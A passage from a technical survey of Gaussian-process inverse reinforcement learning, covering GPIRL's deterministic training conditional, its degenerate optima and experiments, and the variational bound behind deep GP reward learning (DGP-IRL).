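Kᵤᵤ contains the kernel values between inducing points, Kᵣᵣ those between states, and Kᵣᵤ those between states and inducing points, with Kᵤᵣ its transpose. These are the GP regression formulas with u in place of the observations and no noise. The posterior for u and the kernel settings is then

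P(u, β, ξ | 𝒟, Xᵤ) ∝ [ ∫ P(𝒟 | r) P(r | u, β, ξ, Xᵤ) dr ] × P(u, β, ξ | Xᵤ)

The integral in brackets averages over fewer reward functions than the evidence does, because it includes only those that take the values u at the inducing points. It also has no closed form, because it contains the same likelihood.

### Fixing the reward at its conditional mean

Levine and colleagues remove the integral by setting the covariance to zero. The rewards of all states are then exactly Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u, and the bracket becomes the likelihood of that single reward function. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) call this approximation the deterministic training conditional in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*. The "training conditional" is the distribution of the function at the training inputs given u, and it is "deterministic" because the approximation gives it no variance.

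Suppose there is a single feature, the kernel is exp(−½d²) for inputs a distance d apart, and u = (1, −1) at inputs 0 and 2. At 0.5, the correlations with the two inducing points are 0.88 and 0.32. The formula for the mean gives

r(0.5) = 0.85 × 1 + 0.21 × (−1) = 0.65

| Input | Reward used | Variance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

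At 0.5, the full GP would have a standard deviation of 0.42 around 0.65. At 5, it would leave the reward almost unconstrained, whereas the approximation sets it to nearly zero.

Discarding the variance changes the fit most where inducing points are scarce. Suppose a state is far from all of them, so its reward has mean 0 and variance 1. The demonstrator chooses it ten times in a row over an alternative with a known reward of 0. If the reward is fixed at its mean, the probability of these choices is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Averaging over the variance raises it to 0.029, because some possible rewards are high enough to make such choices likely. The deterministic version can make these choices more likely only by changing u or the kernel, which also changes the reward elsewhere.

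The approximation is exact if every state is an inducing point, since the conditional covariance is then zero. Even then, GPIRL does not compute the evidence, because it maximises over u instead of averaging over it.

Levine and colleagues justify the approximation by pointing out that GPIRL uses the mean of the GP to predict rewards in a new environment, so it makes sense to fit the same kind of function during training. The fitted reward is a weighted sum of kernel values, with weights Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u (1.16 and −1.16 in the example). Anahtarci and colleagues used the same form for their traffic game, but GPIRL also learns the kernel and penalises rewards that are unlikely under the prior.

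Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen explain that in ordinary regression, if predictions also follow deterministically from u, the model can produce only as many independent functions as there are inducing points, and with enough data it becomes overconfident. The deterministic training conditional avoids this by restoring the exact variance at prediction time, so uncertainty returns to its prior level far from the inducing points. They also describe a version that keeps each training value's own variance and drops only the correlations. In regression, this version still has exact formulas because the noise is Gaussian. In IRL, it would leave an integral over one unknown per state, and evaluating the integrand would still require solving the planning problem.

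GPIRL as published doesn't restore the variance, although Levine and colleagues suggest doing so. With it, a cautious policy could avoid states with uncertain rewards, and an interactive system could request demonstrations in them. But the variance in the table only measures distance from the inducing points. It is zero at input 0, even though the reward of 1 there was inferred, perhaps from a single ambiguous choice. A cautious policy based on this variance would treat the rewards at inducing points as certain. Correcting this requires a posterior over u, which researchers have since approximated with variational methods.

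### The objective and its degenerate solutions

With the integral gone, GPIRL maximises

log P(𝒟 | r = Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u) − ½ uᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u − ½ log |Kᵤᵤ| + log P(β, ξ | Xᵤ)

apart from a constant. The first term is the likelihood of the demonstrations. The second penalises rewards that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely, such as very different values at two similar inducing points. The third favours simple kernels, and the last is a prior on the kernel settings.

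The gradient comes from the chain rule, as in a neural network. The matrix Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ distributes the differences between observed and expected visits among the inducing points. If observed visits to the state at 0.5 exceed expected visits by 0.10, the likelihood term pushes u₁ and u₂ up, with gradients of 0.085 and 0.021. A standard optimiser, L-BFGS, adjusts u, β and ξ together.

Without the last term, the objective has no maximum. As β shrinks towards zero, −½ log |Kᵤᵤ| grows without limit, and the other terms stay finite if u also shrinks to zero fast enough. Optimization can then drive the reward to zero everywhere, with a kernel that permits nothing else. This can't happen in ordinary regression, because the observed outputs are fixed and a kernel that permits only zero would fit them badly.

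The two-road example shows that the problem comes from maximising over rewards where Bayesian inference would average over them. The driver again takes the first road three times:

| Prior variance of d | Evidence (averaged over d) | Highest value of likelihood × prior density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.125 | 5.0 |

The evidence is highest at the largest of these variances, since three identical choices suggest a real preference. The maximum of likelihood times prior density is greatest at the smallest variance, because narrowing the prior raises its density without limit. Levine and colleagues call the Gaussian terms in u the GP log marginal likelihood. That name is correct in regression, where u would be data, but here they are also fitting u.

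A related failure occurs when relevance weights fall to zero. Suppose two inducing points differ only in the colour of a passing car. If the weight on colour reaches zero, the two points have identical kernel values, so Kᵤᵤ has two identical rows and no inverse. Levine and colleagues explain in their GPIRL poster that one of the points is then redundant and −½ log |Kᵤᵤ| is infinite.

GPIRL prevents this in two ways. First, it assumes a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which multiplies the kernel between different points by exp(−σ² Σ ξₖ). Levine and colleagues fix 2σ² at 0.01 because learning it made no significant difference. If the relevance weights add up to 1, two points that would otherwise coincide have a correlation of 0.995, so the kernel matrix is still invertible. The noise stops helping if all the weights shrink toward zero together, and it doesn't address β.

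The second is the prior

log P(β, ξ | Xᵤ) = −½ tr(Kᵤᵤ⁻²) − Σ log(ξₖ + 1)

The trace is the sum of the squared entries of Kᵤᵤ⁻¹, which become infinite as two inducing points become perfectly dependent. With a single inducing point, the first term is −1/(2β²). At β = 0.01 this is −5,000, while the gain from −½ log β is only 2.3, so shrinking the kernel no longer improves the objective. The second term favors small relevance weights, which removes irrelevant features.

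This prior works, but it isn't a belief about rewards that anyone held in advance. It depends on where the inducing points are. Levine and colleagues defend this dependence on the grounds that GPIRL fixes the points before learning starts. The kernel GPIRL selects is therefore a compromise between fitting the demonstrations and reducing a penalty designed to stop the optimiser from failing.

### Cost and local optima

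At every step, the algorithm rebuilds and inverts Kᵤᵤ. With m inducing points and k features, building it takes time proportional to km² and inverting it takes time proportional to m³. Inverting it would take about a billion operations if all 1,024 states of a 32-by-32 grid were inducing points, compared with about a million for 100 inducing points. Once the number of inducing points is fixed, the number of states affects only Kᵣᵤ, which takes time proportional to the number of states to build. The planning passes take additional time, which inducing points don't reduce.

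The number of points needed depends on the reward. Levine and colleagues note that two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions, but no one knows in advance where to place them. They use every state that the demonstrations visit, plus random states up to a chosen total. This is sensible because it removes the discarded variance at every state the demonstrator reached. But the likelihood also depends on the states the demonstrator avoided, and only the random points cover those.

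Wulfmeier and colleagues argue for neural networks mainly because of this computation time. A reward that changes sharply between similar states needs many inducing points, and each prediction has to compare the new state with all of them. A trained network takes the same time to compute a reward however many demonstrations it learned from. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that GPIRL is the better choice when accuracy matters most, the state space is fairly small and there are few demonstrations. In its benchmark, a competing kernel method was typically about 5% behind GPIRL, and a linear method did worst.

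The objective can also have several peaks. It would have only one if the kernel were fixed and the transitions were deterministic, but learning the kernel removes this guarantee. Two rewards that depend on different features might both fit the same demonstrations better than the rewards in between.

The problem is more serious with a kernel that Levine and colleagues designed for rewards with sudden steps. It first passes each feature through an S-shaped function with a learned centre and width. With a centre of 3 and a width of 0.2, distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.00005, 0.007 and 0.993, which suits a reward that changes abruptly at a distance of 3. But if the width becomes small before the centre is right, moving the centre slightly has no effect on any state's reward, so the gradient is zero and the search stops with the centre in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues needed a few random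 restarts to find good solutions consistently.

### Objectworld

The first test was Objectworld, the 32-by-32 grid that Wulfmeier and colleagues later used to test their network. In each cell, the agent can stay or move in one of four directions, but each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a random direction instead. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. Two outer colours determine the reward, and all the other colours are distractors.

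The algorithms received either continuous or discrete features. The continuous features were distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, giving four features for two colours. The discrete features recorded whether each distance was below each whole number from 1 to 32, giving 128 features for two colours. GPIRL used the step-friendly kernel for the continuous features.

Levine and colleagues generated between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each from the maximum entropy policy. They compared GPIRL with linear maximum entropy IRL, both with and without a preference for sparse weights, and with FIRL, an earlier method of theirs that builds new features by combining the given ones but assumes an optimal demonstrator. They scored each method by its expected value difference on the original grid and on four new grids with the objects rearranged. They repeated each test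 eight times.

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on the new grids. The other methods improved with more data but still performed worse. The linear method could not represent the reward, and FIRL learned an overly complicated reward that made the demonstrator's random mistakes look optimal. In a second test, with 32 demonstrations and up to 12 colours, GPIRL stayed accurate as the number of distractors increased, which suggests that the relevance weights worked as intended.

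These demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that GPIRL assumes, so the experiment is a good test of the GP prior and the deterministic approximation but provides little evidence about whether the likelihood suits real people. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods. They expect ordinary maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when the given features already form a good linear basis.

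### The highway task

The second test used a three-lane driving simulator. All other vehicles travel at one constant speed, and the agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Each vehicle is a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features are the agent's speed and lane, and the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead and behind in the various lanes.

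The demonstrator drives as fast as possible, but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. As with the rush-hour driver, a weighted sum of features can't represent this preference, because the effect of speed depends on whether police are nearby.

Levine and colleagues first used 2 to 64 simulated demonstrations of 32 steps each. With discrete features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the highway where it learned, but much better on new ones. They conclude that the other methods had learned reasonable rewards in terms of the wrong features. With continuous features, the linear methods had difficulty even on the original highway.

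Levine and colleagues then replaced the simulated demonstrations with 2 to 16 from a human driver following the same rule. The human drove imperfectly, but GPIRL still recovered the intended reward more accurately than the other methods. It performed similarly with human and simulated demonstrations, which they take as a sign that the maximum entropy model describes human errors reasonably well. This evidence is useful because the errors did not come from the model. But the driver was following a rule the researchers had written, which let them score the result. People driving as they please may have preferences that depend on things outside the feature list.

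### Comparing actions in pairs

Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, keep the GP prior but replace the likelihood. They also call their method GPIRL, though it has little in common with the method of the same name except the prior. They represent each observed choice as a preference graph, with an arrow from the chosen action to every action that the demonstrator could have taken instead. If the demonstrator chose a over b in state s, the probability of the arrow is

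Φ( ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy the comparison is.

Qiao and Beling's important change is to compute Q for a demonstrator who continues to follow the observed actions, which they assume are optimal. Because the policy is fixed, Q is a linear function of the rewards and involves no maximum or log-sum-exp. For a given kernel, finding the most probable reward is then a convex problem with no poor local peaks. Φ still makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so they choose the kernel settings using a Laplace approximation to the evidence. GPIRL has no such estimate of the evidence.

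The drawback is a weaker model of behaviour. A demonstrator who often makes mistakes contradicts the assumption behind Q. Treating the arrows as independent also distorts the probabilities when there are more than two actions. If three actions are equally good, each should be chosen with probability one third, but multiplying the probabilities of two arrows, one half each, gives one quarter.

Qiao and Beling compared their GP method with Ng and Russell's linear method in a gridworld where a move succeeded 65% of the time. They measured how often an agent trained on the learned reward reached the demonstrator's goal. The GP method was more accurate, especially with few observations, and its results varied less. In a second test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to escape a valley. With observations from only half of the states, an agent trained on the learned reward escaped about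 as quickly as one trained on the true reward. Qiao and Beling did not test the method against maximum entropy IRL, so the results support GP rewards more than this likelihood.

### Learning from what not to do

Good demonstrators spend most of their time in high-reward states, so their behaviour provides little detail about the bad ones. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, add demonstrations of what not to do. They give each demonstrator a proficiency l between −1 and +1, and multiply the kernel between two demonstrators' rewards by

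cos( (π/2) |l − l′| )

The factor is 1 for two experts, 0 for an expert and someone with proficiency 0, and −1 for an expert and someone with proficiency −1, who tries to maximise the exact opposite of the expert's reward. With this factor, every demonstration can contribute to one estimate of the expert's reward. The rest of the method follows GPIRL, including the deterministic training conditional.

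Lee and colleagues tested this on a 32-by-32 Objectworld with rewards of 1, −2 and 0. Each method received the same total number of demonstrations, and the table shows the average expected value difference over eight runs:

| Demonstrations | Linear maximum entropy | GPIRL | Leveraged GP, 30% negative | Leveraged GP, 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.33 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 15.68 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
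| 160 | 13.79 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 640 | 13.70 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Both GP methods reduced the loss by more than 95% compared with the linear method, which supports the original Objectworld result. The benefit of negative demonstrations is much less certain. With 30% negative demonstrations, the leveraged method matched or beat GPIRL at every sample size tested. With 50%, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse, and the differences are small given that the results are averages of eight runs.

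Negative demonstrations of this kind may also be hard to obtain. A driver who crashes was probably still trying to reach a destination, and so drove well for much of the journey. Lee and colleagues note that a failed demonstration may contain desirable behaviour, whereas their model requires a demonstrator who deliberately seeks out the worst states. On the highway task, that demonstrator would look for police vehicles and speed past them.

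## Learned latent features: the deep Gaussian process reward and why standard inference fails

GPIRL's standard kernel gives similar rewards to states with similar features. This suits Objectworld, where states with the same reward form separate clusters when Jin and colleagues plot them by distance to the two relevant colours. It does not suit binary world, where states with four blue cells out of nine are the best and states with five are the worst. Jin and colleagues' method, DGP-IRL, adds a first layer that learns new features, and its kernel compares states by those features instead. The new features are unobserved, so the model has to integrate over them as well.

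### Changing which states count as similar

Suppose a GP kernel for binary world gives each of the nine cells a relevance weight of 1. The rewards of two states that differ in k cells then have a correlation of exp(−k/2). The table compares this kernel with one that uses only the number of blue cells, with a relevance weight of 4:

| Pair of states | Cells that differ | Correlation using the nine cells | Correlation using the blue count |
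|---|---|---|---|
| Four blue and five blue (opposite rewards) | 1 to 9 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Two different patterns of four blue (same reward) | 2 to 8 | 0.02 to 0.37 | 1 |

Adjusting the relevance weights of the nine cells doesn't solve the problem. Raising them all makes the 512 patterns nearly independent, so the GP can fit the patterns in the demonstrations but can't predict the rewards of new patterns. Lowering one makes the kernel less sensitive to a cell that matters as much as the others.

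The kernel that Levine and colleagues designed for GPIRL to handle steps in the reward is an early form of learned feature, but it transforms each feature separately. Each feature in binary world has only two values, so transforming it has the same effect as changing its relevance weight, and changing these weights cannot produce a count across features.

The count is easy for a GP to learn because it changes by only one when a cell changes colour. The reward is also a fairly simple function of the count. Stacking two GPs lets the model learn the two functions separately, although it has to learn from the demonstrations that counting is useful.

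### The model from features to demonstrations

DGP-IRL describes how the demonstrations arise in four steps:

1. The first GP turns the given features X into latent features B. Each latent feature is a separate function of X, and its values across all states have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance K_XX.
2. Independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/λ turns B into a noisy copy, B′.
3. The second GP turns B′ into rewards r, with mean zero and covariance K_B′B′.
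4. The demonstrator plans with these rewards and chooses actions according to the maximum entropy model.

The joint distribution is the product of the four steps:

p(𝒟, r, B′, B | X) = p(𝒟 | r) p(r | B′) p(B′ | B) p(B | X)

On a 32-by-32 grid with two latent features, B and B′ each contain 2,048 unknown values, and r contains another 1,024. Because B and the noise are both Gaussian, we can integrate B out exactly, which leaves B′ with covariance K_XX + I/λ. *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Salimbeni and Deisenroth, 2017) also includes the noise in the kernel, to simplify its notation.

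Jin and colleagues also give each layer its own inducing points. The vector u holds rewards at chosen locations in the latent space, and v holds latent features at a subset of the given states. The joint distribution becomes

p(𝒟, r, u, B′, B, v | X) = p(𝒟 | r) p(r | u, B′) p(u) p(B′ | B) p(B | v, X) p(v)

The two layers use different sparse approximations. The first keeps each latent value's variance given v but drops the correlations between states. The second makes the rewards deterministic given u and B′, as in GPIRL. Ideally, training would maximise the evidence p(𝒟 | X), the integral of this product over r, u, B′, B and v.

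### A prior over rewards that is no longer Gaussian

A single-layer GP has a Gaussian prior over rewards, and only the likelihood makes the posterior non-Gaussian. In the deep model, the prior is non-Gaussian too. For two states whose rewards have variance 1, let ρ be the correlation that the second kernel calculates from their latent features. The log density of the two rewards is

−½ log(1 − ρ²) − (r₁² − 2ρr₁r₂ + r₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

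plus a constant. The first term comes from the determinant of the covariance matrix and the second from its inverse. Both depend on the latent features through ρ, so averaging over uncertain latent features mixes Gaussians with different covariances. The result is not generally Gaussian.

For example, suppose the two states are equally likely to be identical in latent space (ρ = 1) or so far apart that their rewards are independent (ρ = 0). Let d be the difference between the two rewards. In the first case d is exactly 0, and in the second it is Gaussian with variance 2. Its overall variance is therefore 1, and the average of d⁴ is ½ × 3 × 2² = 6. The kurtosis, which is the average of d⁴ divided by the squared variance, is therefore 6, compared with 3 for any Gaussian.

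| | Uncertain latent features | Gaussian with the same covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the difference | 6 | 3 |
| Chance that the rewards differ by less than 0.1 | 53% | 8% |
| Chance that they differ by more than 3 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

This prior is useful for learning features because it allows two states to be the same kind of place without assuming that they are. But it complicates inference even when we observe a reward directly. If r₁ is 2, the Gaussian predicts that r₂ is around 1. Under the mixture, r₂ is exactly 2 with probability one half, and otherwise we have learned nothing about it. The average is still 1, but that is a poor summary of these two possibilities.

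### The standard bound requires Gaussian outputs

In *Deep Gaussian Processes*, Damianou and Lawrence (2012) showed how to approximately integrate over latent features when the outputs are ordinary measurements. They add inducing points to each layer and choose a variational distribution that includes the exact GP conditionals given those points. These conditionals contain the troublesome inverses and determinants, but they cancel when the model's density is divided by the variational one. The remaining terms give a closed-form lower bound on the log evidence.

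The formula depends on the outputs being Gaussian. If y is a noisy measurement of a function value f, its log density is −(y − f)²/2σ² plus a constant, so averaging it requires only the averages of f and f². These depend on averages of kernel values over the uncertain latent features, which can be calculated for some kernels. If a latent feature b has mean μ and variance s, for example, then

E[ exp(−½(b − z)²) ] = exp( −½(μ − z)²/(1 + s) ) / √(1 + s)

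where z is the position of an inducing point. If μ = z and s = 1, the average kernel value is 0.71, compared with 1 if b were known exactly.

IRL requires the average of Σ(Q − V), where V contains nested logarithms of sums of exponentials. The averages of r and r² are not enough to calculate it. Damianou and Lawrence note that analytic integration already fails for GP classification, where a single function value passes through an S-shaped curve, and they do not pursue that case. Integration is even harder with a planner, because each choice can depend on the rewards of many states.

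Their results explain why a deep GP seemed attractive for IRL, where demonstrations are often scarce. They trained models with one to five layers on only 150 images of handwritten digits, and the lower bound on the evidence increased with depth. When they classified each image by its nearest neighbour in the learned feature space, the one-layer model made five mistakes and the five-layer model made one.

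The bound has weaknesses in regression too. Salimbeni and Deisenroth point out that its variational distribution treats the inputs to each layer as independent of the previous layer's outputs, so it loses the correlations between layers and probably underestimates the variance. When they optimised the bound, some layers stopped contributing because noise overwhelmed their signal.

### Why removing the reward's variance is not enough

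In a single-layer model, GPIRL's zero-variance step determines every reward exactly once u is fixed, because the given features are known. In the deep model, the same step gives

r = K_B′Z K_ZZ⁻¹ u

where Z contains the positions of the inducing points in latent space. The rewards are now an exact function of B′, but B′ is still uncertain.

In the earlier GPIRL example, with u = (1, −1) at inputs 0 and 2, the input can instead be a position in latent space. A state known to be at position 1 has a reward of exactly 0. If its position is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its reward could be 0.65 (at position 0.5) or −0.65 (at position 1.5). This uncertainty in position gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.56, nearly as large as the 0.59 that the zero-variance step removed at position 1.

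The likelihood therefore still has to be averaged over B′, and each value of B′ gives the planner a different set of rewards. Jin and colleagues remove the integral over B′ with a further approximation, a variational distribution that puts all its probability on one value of B′ and one value of u.

### Why the Laplace approximation looked impractical

In a single sentence, Jin and colleagues rule out the Laplace approximation because the latent variables appear inside inverse covariance matrices and the rewards affect the demonstrations only through planning. Neither reason is decisive, since the approximation needs a peak and the curvature around it, and the maximum entropy likelihood is differentiable.

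The number of unknowns does not by itself rule out the Laplace approximation either. With two latent features on a 32-by-32 grid, B′ and r together have 3,072 unknowns, and factorising a matrix of that size takes about 10 billion multiplications. Antorán Cabiscol has since applied a version of the approximation that replaces the network with a linear model around the fitted weights to an image classifier with 25 million parameters.

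The shape of the posterior is a more serious problem. Without inducing points or added noise in the second kernel, the joint density of B′ and r has no maximum. As the latent features and rewards of two states become equal, the determinant of K_B′B′ approaches zero and the density grows without limit. Fixed inducing points prevent this, but the posterior can still have a ridge instead of an isolated peak. This happens if the second kernel gives two latent features equal weight, because rotating the latent space then changes neither the distances between states nor the prior probability of the latent features. The curvature along the ridge is zero, so the fitted Gaussian would have infinite variance in that direction.

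Such a ridge is harmless in itself, because every point on it gives the same rewards. Separate peaks that group the states differently are worse, because they can predict different rewards in a new environment, and the Laplace approximation describes only one of them. *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) reports that deep GP posteriors often have several peaks, strong dependencies between parameters and regions of high curvature. The Laplace approximation could still be reasonable for r alone if B′ were fixed, but the integral over B′ would remain.

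### What "intractable" means here

Jin and colleagues state in the abstract of their published paper that adding IRL to the latent structure makes existing deep GP inference intractable. "Intractable" can mean that an integral has no exact formula or that no computer could approximate it in a reasonable time. *Amortized Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses the term in the first sense, describing a distribution as analytically intractable but easy to approximate by sampling.

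Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, call Bayesian reward learning "doubly-intractable" because a robot must consider all possible trajectories and all possible rewards. With a deep GP, it must also consider all possible latent features. On a small grid, dynamic programming handles the trajectories exactly, so only the rewards and latent features need to be approximated.

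Salimbeni and Deisenroth handle those two by sampling. They give the inducing values in each layer a Gaussian variational distribution and keep the exact GP conditionals between layers. To estimate the bound, they draw values for the first layer, use them as inputs to the second, and continue to the output. Applied to a two-layer reward model, the bound would be

log p(𝒟 | X) ≥ E[log p(𝒟 | r)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)) − KL(q(v) ‖ p(v))

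where the expectation is over sampled rewards. Each sample requires a value and a gradient for the log-likelihood, and the planner can supply both. The method scales well in regression. On a billion New York taxi journeys, a five-layer model predicted journey times with 21% less error than a single-layer GP.

To work for IRL, their algorithm would have to draw the rewards of all states together. It now draws the output for each input separately, because it assumes that each observation depends on the function value at only one input. But a driver's choice depends on the rewards of several states at once. Suppose two roads always have equal rewards, each with variance 1. The average log probability of choosing the first road is log ½ = −0.69. Drawing the two rewards independently would give −0.90, because it would create differences between roads that are always equally good.

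### What sampling through a planner would cost

On a 32-by-32 grid with five actions and up to five possible next states per action, each update of the soft values takes about 26,000 multiplications. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 updates reduce the initial error to less than 0.01% of its size. A solution therefore takes about 2.6 million multiplications, and the forward pass for the gradient takes about as many. Ten reward samples at each of 2,000 training steps bring the total to about 100 billion, which would take less than two minutes at a billion multiplications per second.

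On this grid, drawing the rewards could take longer than planning with them. The covariance of the rewards depends on the sampled latent features, so each sample needs a new factorisation of a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix. This takes about 360 million multiplications, 70 times as many as the planner needs. Drawing u and computing the remaining rewards with the zero-variance formula avoids this factorisation. GPIRL introduced that approximation to remove an integral, but here it would also reduce the computation needed for sampling.

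A real map requires much more computation. For the Pittsburgh taxi data, a single pass through the training trips could take over 100 billion multiplications, so 20,000 reward samples would take about 2 × 10¹⁵. That is a lot of computation, but modern hardware can do it. But for a robot without a known model of its environment, solving the planning problem for each sample might require training a new policy, and doing that 20,000 times would be impractical.

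Markov chain Monte Carlo is another option. *Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* (Ming and Williamson, 2026) extends deep GPs to outputs such as counts and categories. Its sampler updates one layer at a time. To update a latent layer, it uses only the Gaussian distributions that connect that layer to its neighbours, and it evaluates the likelihood only when it updates the final layer. In an IRL version, only the reward updates would require planning. Ming and Williamson assume that each output depends only on the final-layer values at its own input, but the final-layer update could use a planner's likelihood instead.

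However, updating one layer at a time can be slow. In the earlier example, two states are either identical or independent. If they are identical in the current sample, their rewards are exactly equal. Independent states would have equal rewards with probability zero, so the next update keeps them identical, and the sampler never reaches the half of the distribution where they are independent. Noise in a real model makes the switch possible, but it may still be rare.

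*Bayesian Deep Gaussian Processes for Correlated Functional Data* (2025) avoids this problem for Gaussian measurements by integrating out the final layer exactly and then sampling the latent layer. A planner's likelihood does not allow this integration. Convergence can be difficult even in regression. In the case study in *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling*, four of ten chains from an established deep GP sampler failed to converge, as did one of ten from each of two other methods.

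A newer method could sample the rewards if the latent features were fixed. In *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything*, Moss, Astfalck and colleagues (2026) gradually transform random noise into a sample from a GP posterior, using the likelihood and its gradient at many trial functions. They used it with likelihoods based on physical equations and on a language model's judgement, and those samples took less than five seconds. But the method is for a single-layer GP, and they advise choosing reasonable kernel settings beforehand. In DGP-IRL, the latent features that determine the kernel are also unknown.

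Sampling may not improve predictions much. *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation* (Chang and Sung, 2026) uses a point estimate of the latent features at the training inputs. Across simulated and real regression problems, its predictions were consistently competitive with those from Salimbeni and Deisenroth's method and two sampling methods. This gives some support for using point estimates in DGP-IRL, but the regression data contain a direct measurement at every training input. Demonstrations provide only indirect evidence about rewards, so several sets of latent features may remain plausible.

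No published method seems to sample a deep GP reward through a planner. Jin and colleagues had good reason to rule out the standard deep GP bound when they first released their paper in 2015, because Salimbeni and Deisenroth's method did not yet exist. Sampling takes little compute on small grids, so researchers could now compare it with DGP-IRL on binary world to measure how much DGP-IRL loses by using a single value of B′.

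## The variational bound for the deep model and what it achieved

Jin and colleagues make the deep model manageable by choosing an approximate posterior that gives each state's reward a single value. Each training step then requires solving only one planning problem, as with a neural network. However, this choice removes most of the uncertainty in the Gaussian processes (GPs), and what remains has no effect on the predicted rewards.

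### The approximate posterior

The feature layer is the GP that turns given features into latent features, and the reward layer is the GP that turns latent features into rewards. With one latent feature, B, B′ and v are vectors. With several, the terms below that involve B, B′ or v become sums over the latent features.

Let W contain the features of the K states that serve as inducing points for the feature layer, and let A = K_XW K_WW⁻¹. Given v, the latent features B have mean Av and a diagonal covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance that v leaves unexplained at each state. The approximate posterior treats each unknown as follows:

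| Unknown | Approximate posterior | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards r | Exact value given u and B′ | Nothing |
| Inducing rewards u | Point mass at ũ | ũ |
| Noisy latent features B′ | Point mass at Aṽ | Nothing beyond ṽ |
| Latent features B | Exact conditional given v | Nothing |
| Inducing latent features v | Gaussian with mean ṽ and covariance G | ṽ and G |

A point mass is a distribution that puts all its probability on one value. For B′, that value is the mean of B under the approximation, so B′ can't vary independently of ṽ.

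### Deriving the bound

The variational lower bound is the average of log p − log q, where p is the joint density of the demonstrations and all the unknowns, q is the approximate posterior, and the average is over q. The joint density is

p(𝒟 | r) p(r | u, B′) p(u) p(B′ | B) p(B | v, X) p(v)

and the approximate posterior is

p(r | u, B′) q(u) q(B′) p(B | v, X) q(v)

Two factors appear in both, p(r | u, B′) and p(B | v, X), so they cancel. Damianou and Lawrence used the same cancellation in their bound for ordinary deep GPs. It removes the large covariance matrix of B from the calculation. What remains is

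E[log p(𝒟 | r)] + E[log p(u)] + E[log p(B′ | B)] − KL(q(v) ‖ p(v)) − E[log q(u)] − E[log q(B′)]

The last two terms are infinite for point masses, and the published bound leaves them out.

The first expectation was the obstacle in the standard method. Here, q allows only one reward function:

r̃ = K_B̃Z K_ZZ⁻¹ ũ, where B̃ = Aṽ

and Z contains the positions of the reward layer's inducing points. The expectation is therefore log p(𝒟 | r̃), which one planning calculation can provide.

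The term for B′ is the log density of Gaussian noise with variance 1/λ, averaged over B:

(n/2) log(λ/2π) − (λ/2) E‖B̃ − B‖²

where n is the number of states. B̃ is the mean of B, so the expected squared distance is the sum of the variances of B. These have two sources, the unexplained variance Σ and the uncertainty about v. The complete objective is

L = log p(𝒟 | r̃) + log N(ũ; 0, K_ZZ) − KL( N(ṽ, G) ‖ N(0, K_WW) ) − (λ/2) tr(Σ + AGAᵀ) + (n/2) log(λ/2π)

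where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

### What each term does

The first term is the maximum entropy log-likelihood, which does not involve G. Its gradients with respect to ũ and ṽ come from applying the chain rule through both layers, as in a neural network.

The second is the GP prior on the inducing rewards, as in GPIRL, except that the kernel compares the points in latent space.

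The third compares the Gaussian for v with its prior. Written out, it is

KL = ½ [ tr(K_WW⁻¹G) + ṽᵀK_WW⁻¹ṽ − K + log |K_WW| − log |G| ]

The part containing ṽ favours latent features that vary smoothly with the given features. The parts containing G prevent the Gaussian from becoming too narrow or too wide relative to the prior.

The trace term penalises latent features that v doesn't determine well. Suppose there is one state and one inducing point, with kernel variance 1 and λ = 10. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the unexplained variance is 0.36 and the best G is 0.14, so the penalty is 5 × (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.14) = 2.2. If the correlation is 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.55. Training can reduce the penalty by making the kernel smoother or by placing inducing points closer to the states.

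Only the diagonal of Σ appears in the objective, so the feature layer's sparse approximation, which drops the correlations between states given v, does not change the bound. With the exact GP conditional, B would cancel in the same way and leave the same trace.

### Cost and new states

With K inducing points, the slowest matrix calculation takes time proportional to nK², compared with n³ for a full GP layer. On a 32-by-32 grid with K = 100, this cuts the number of operations from about a billion to about 10 million. For a network with 300,000 road segments, the number would fall from 2.7 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁹. These figures exclude planning.

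The reduction depends on a small K being enough. Bajgar and colleagues point out that it is difficult to cover a high-dimensional space densely with inducing points. DGP-IRL partly avoids this problem because the reward layer's points are in latent space, which may have only two dimensions, but the feature layer's points are still in the original feature space.

To predict the reward of a new state with features x⋆, the method passes it through both layers:

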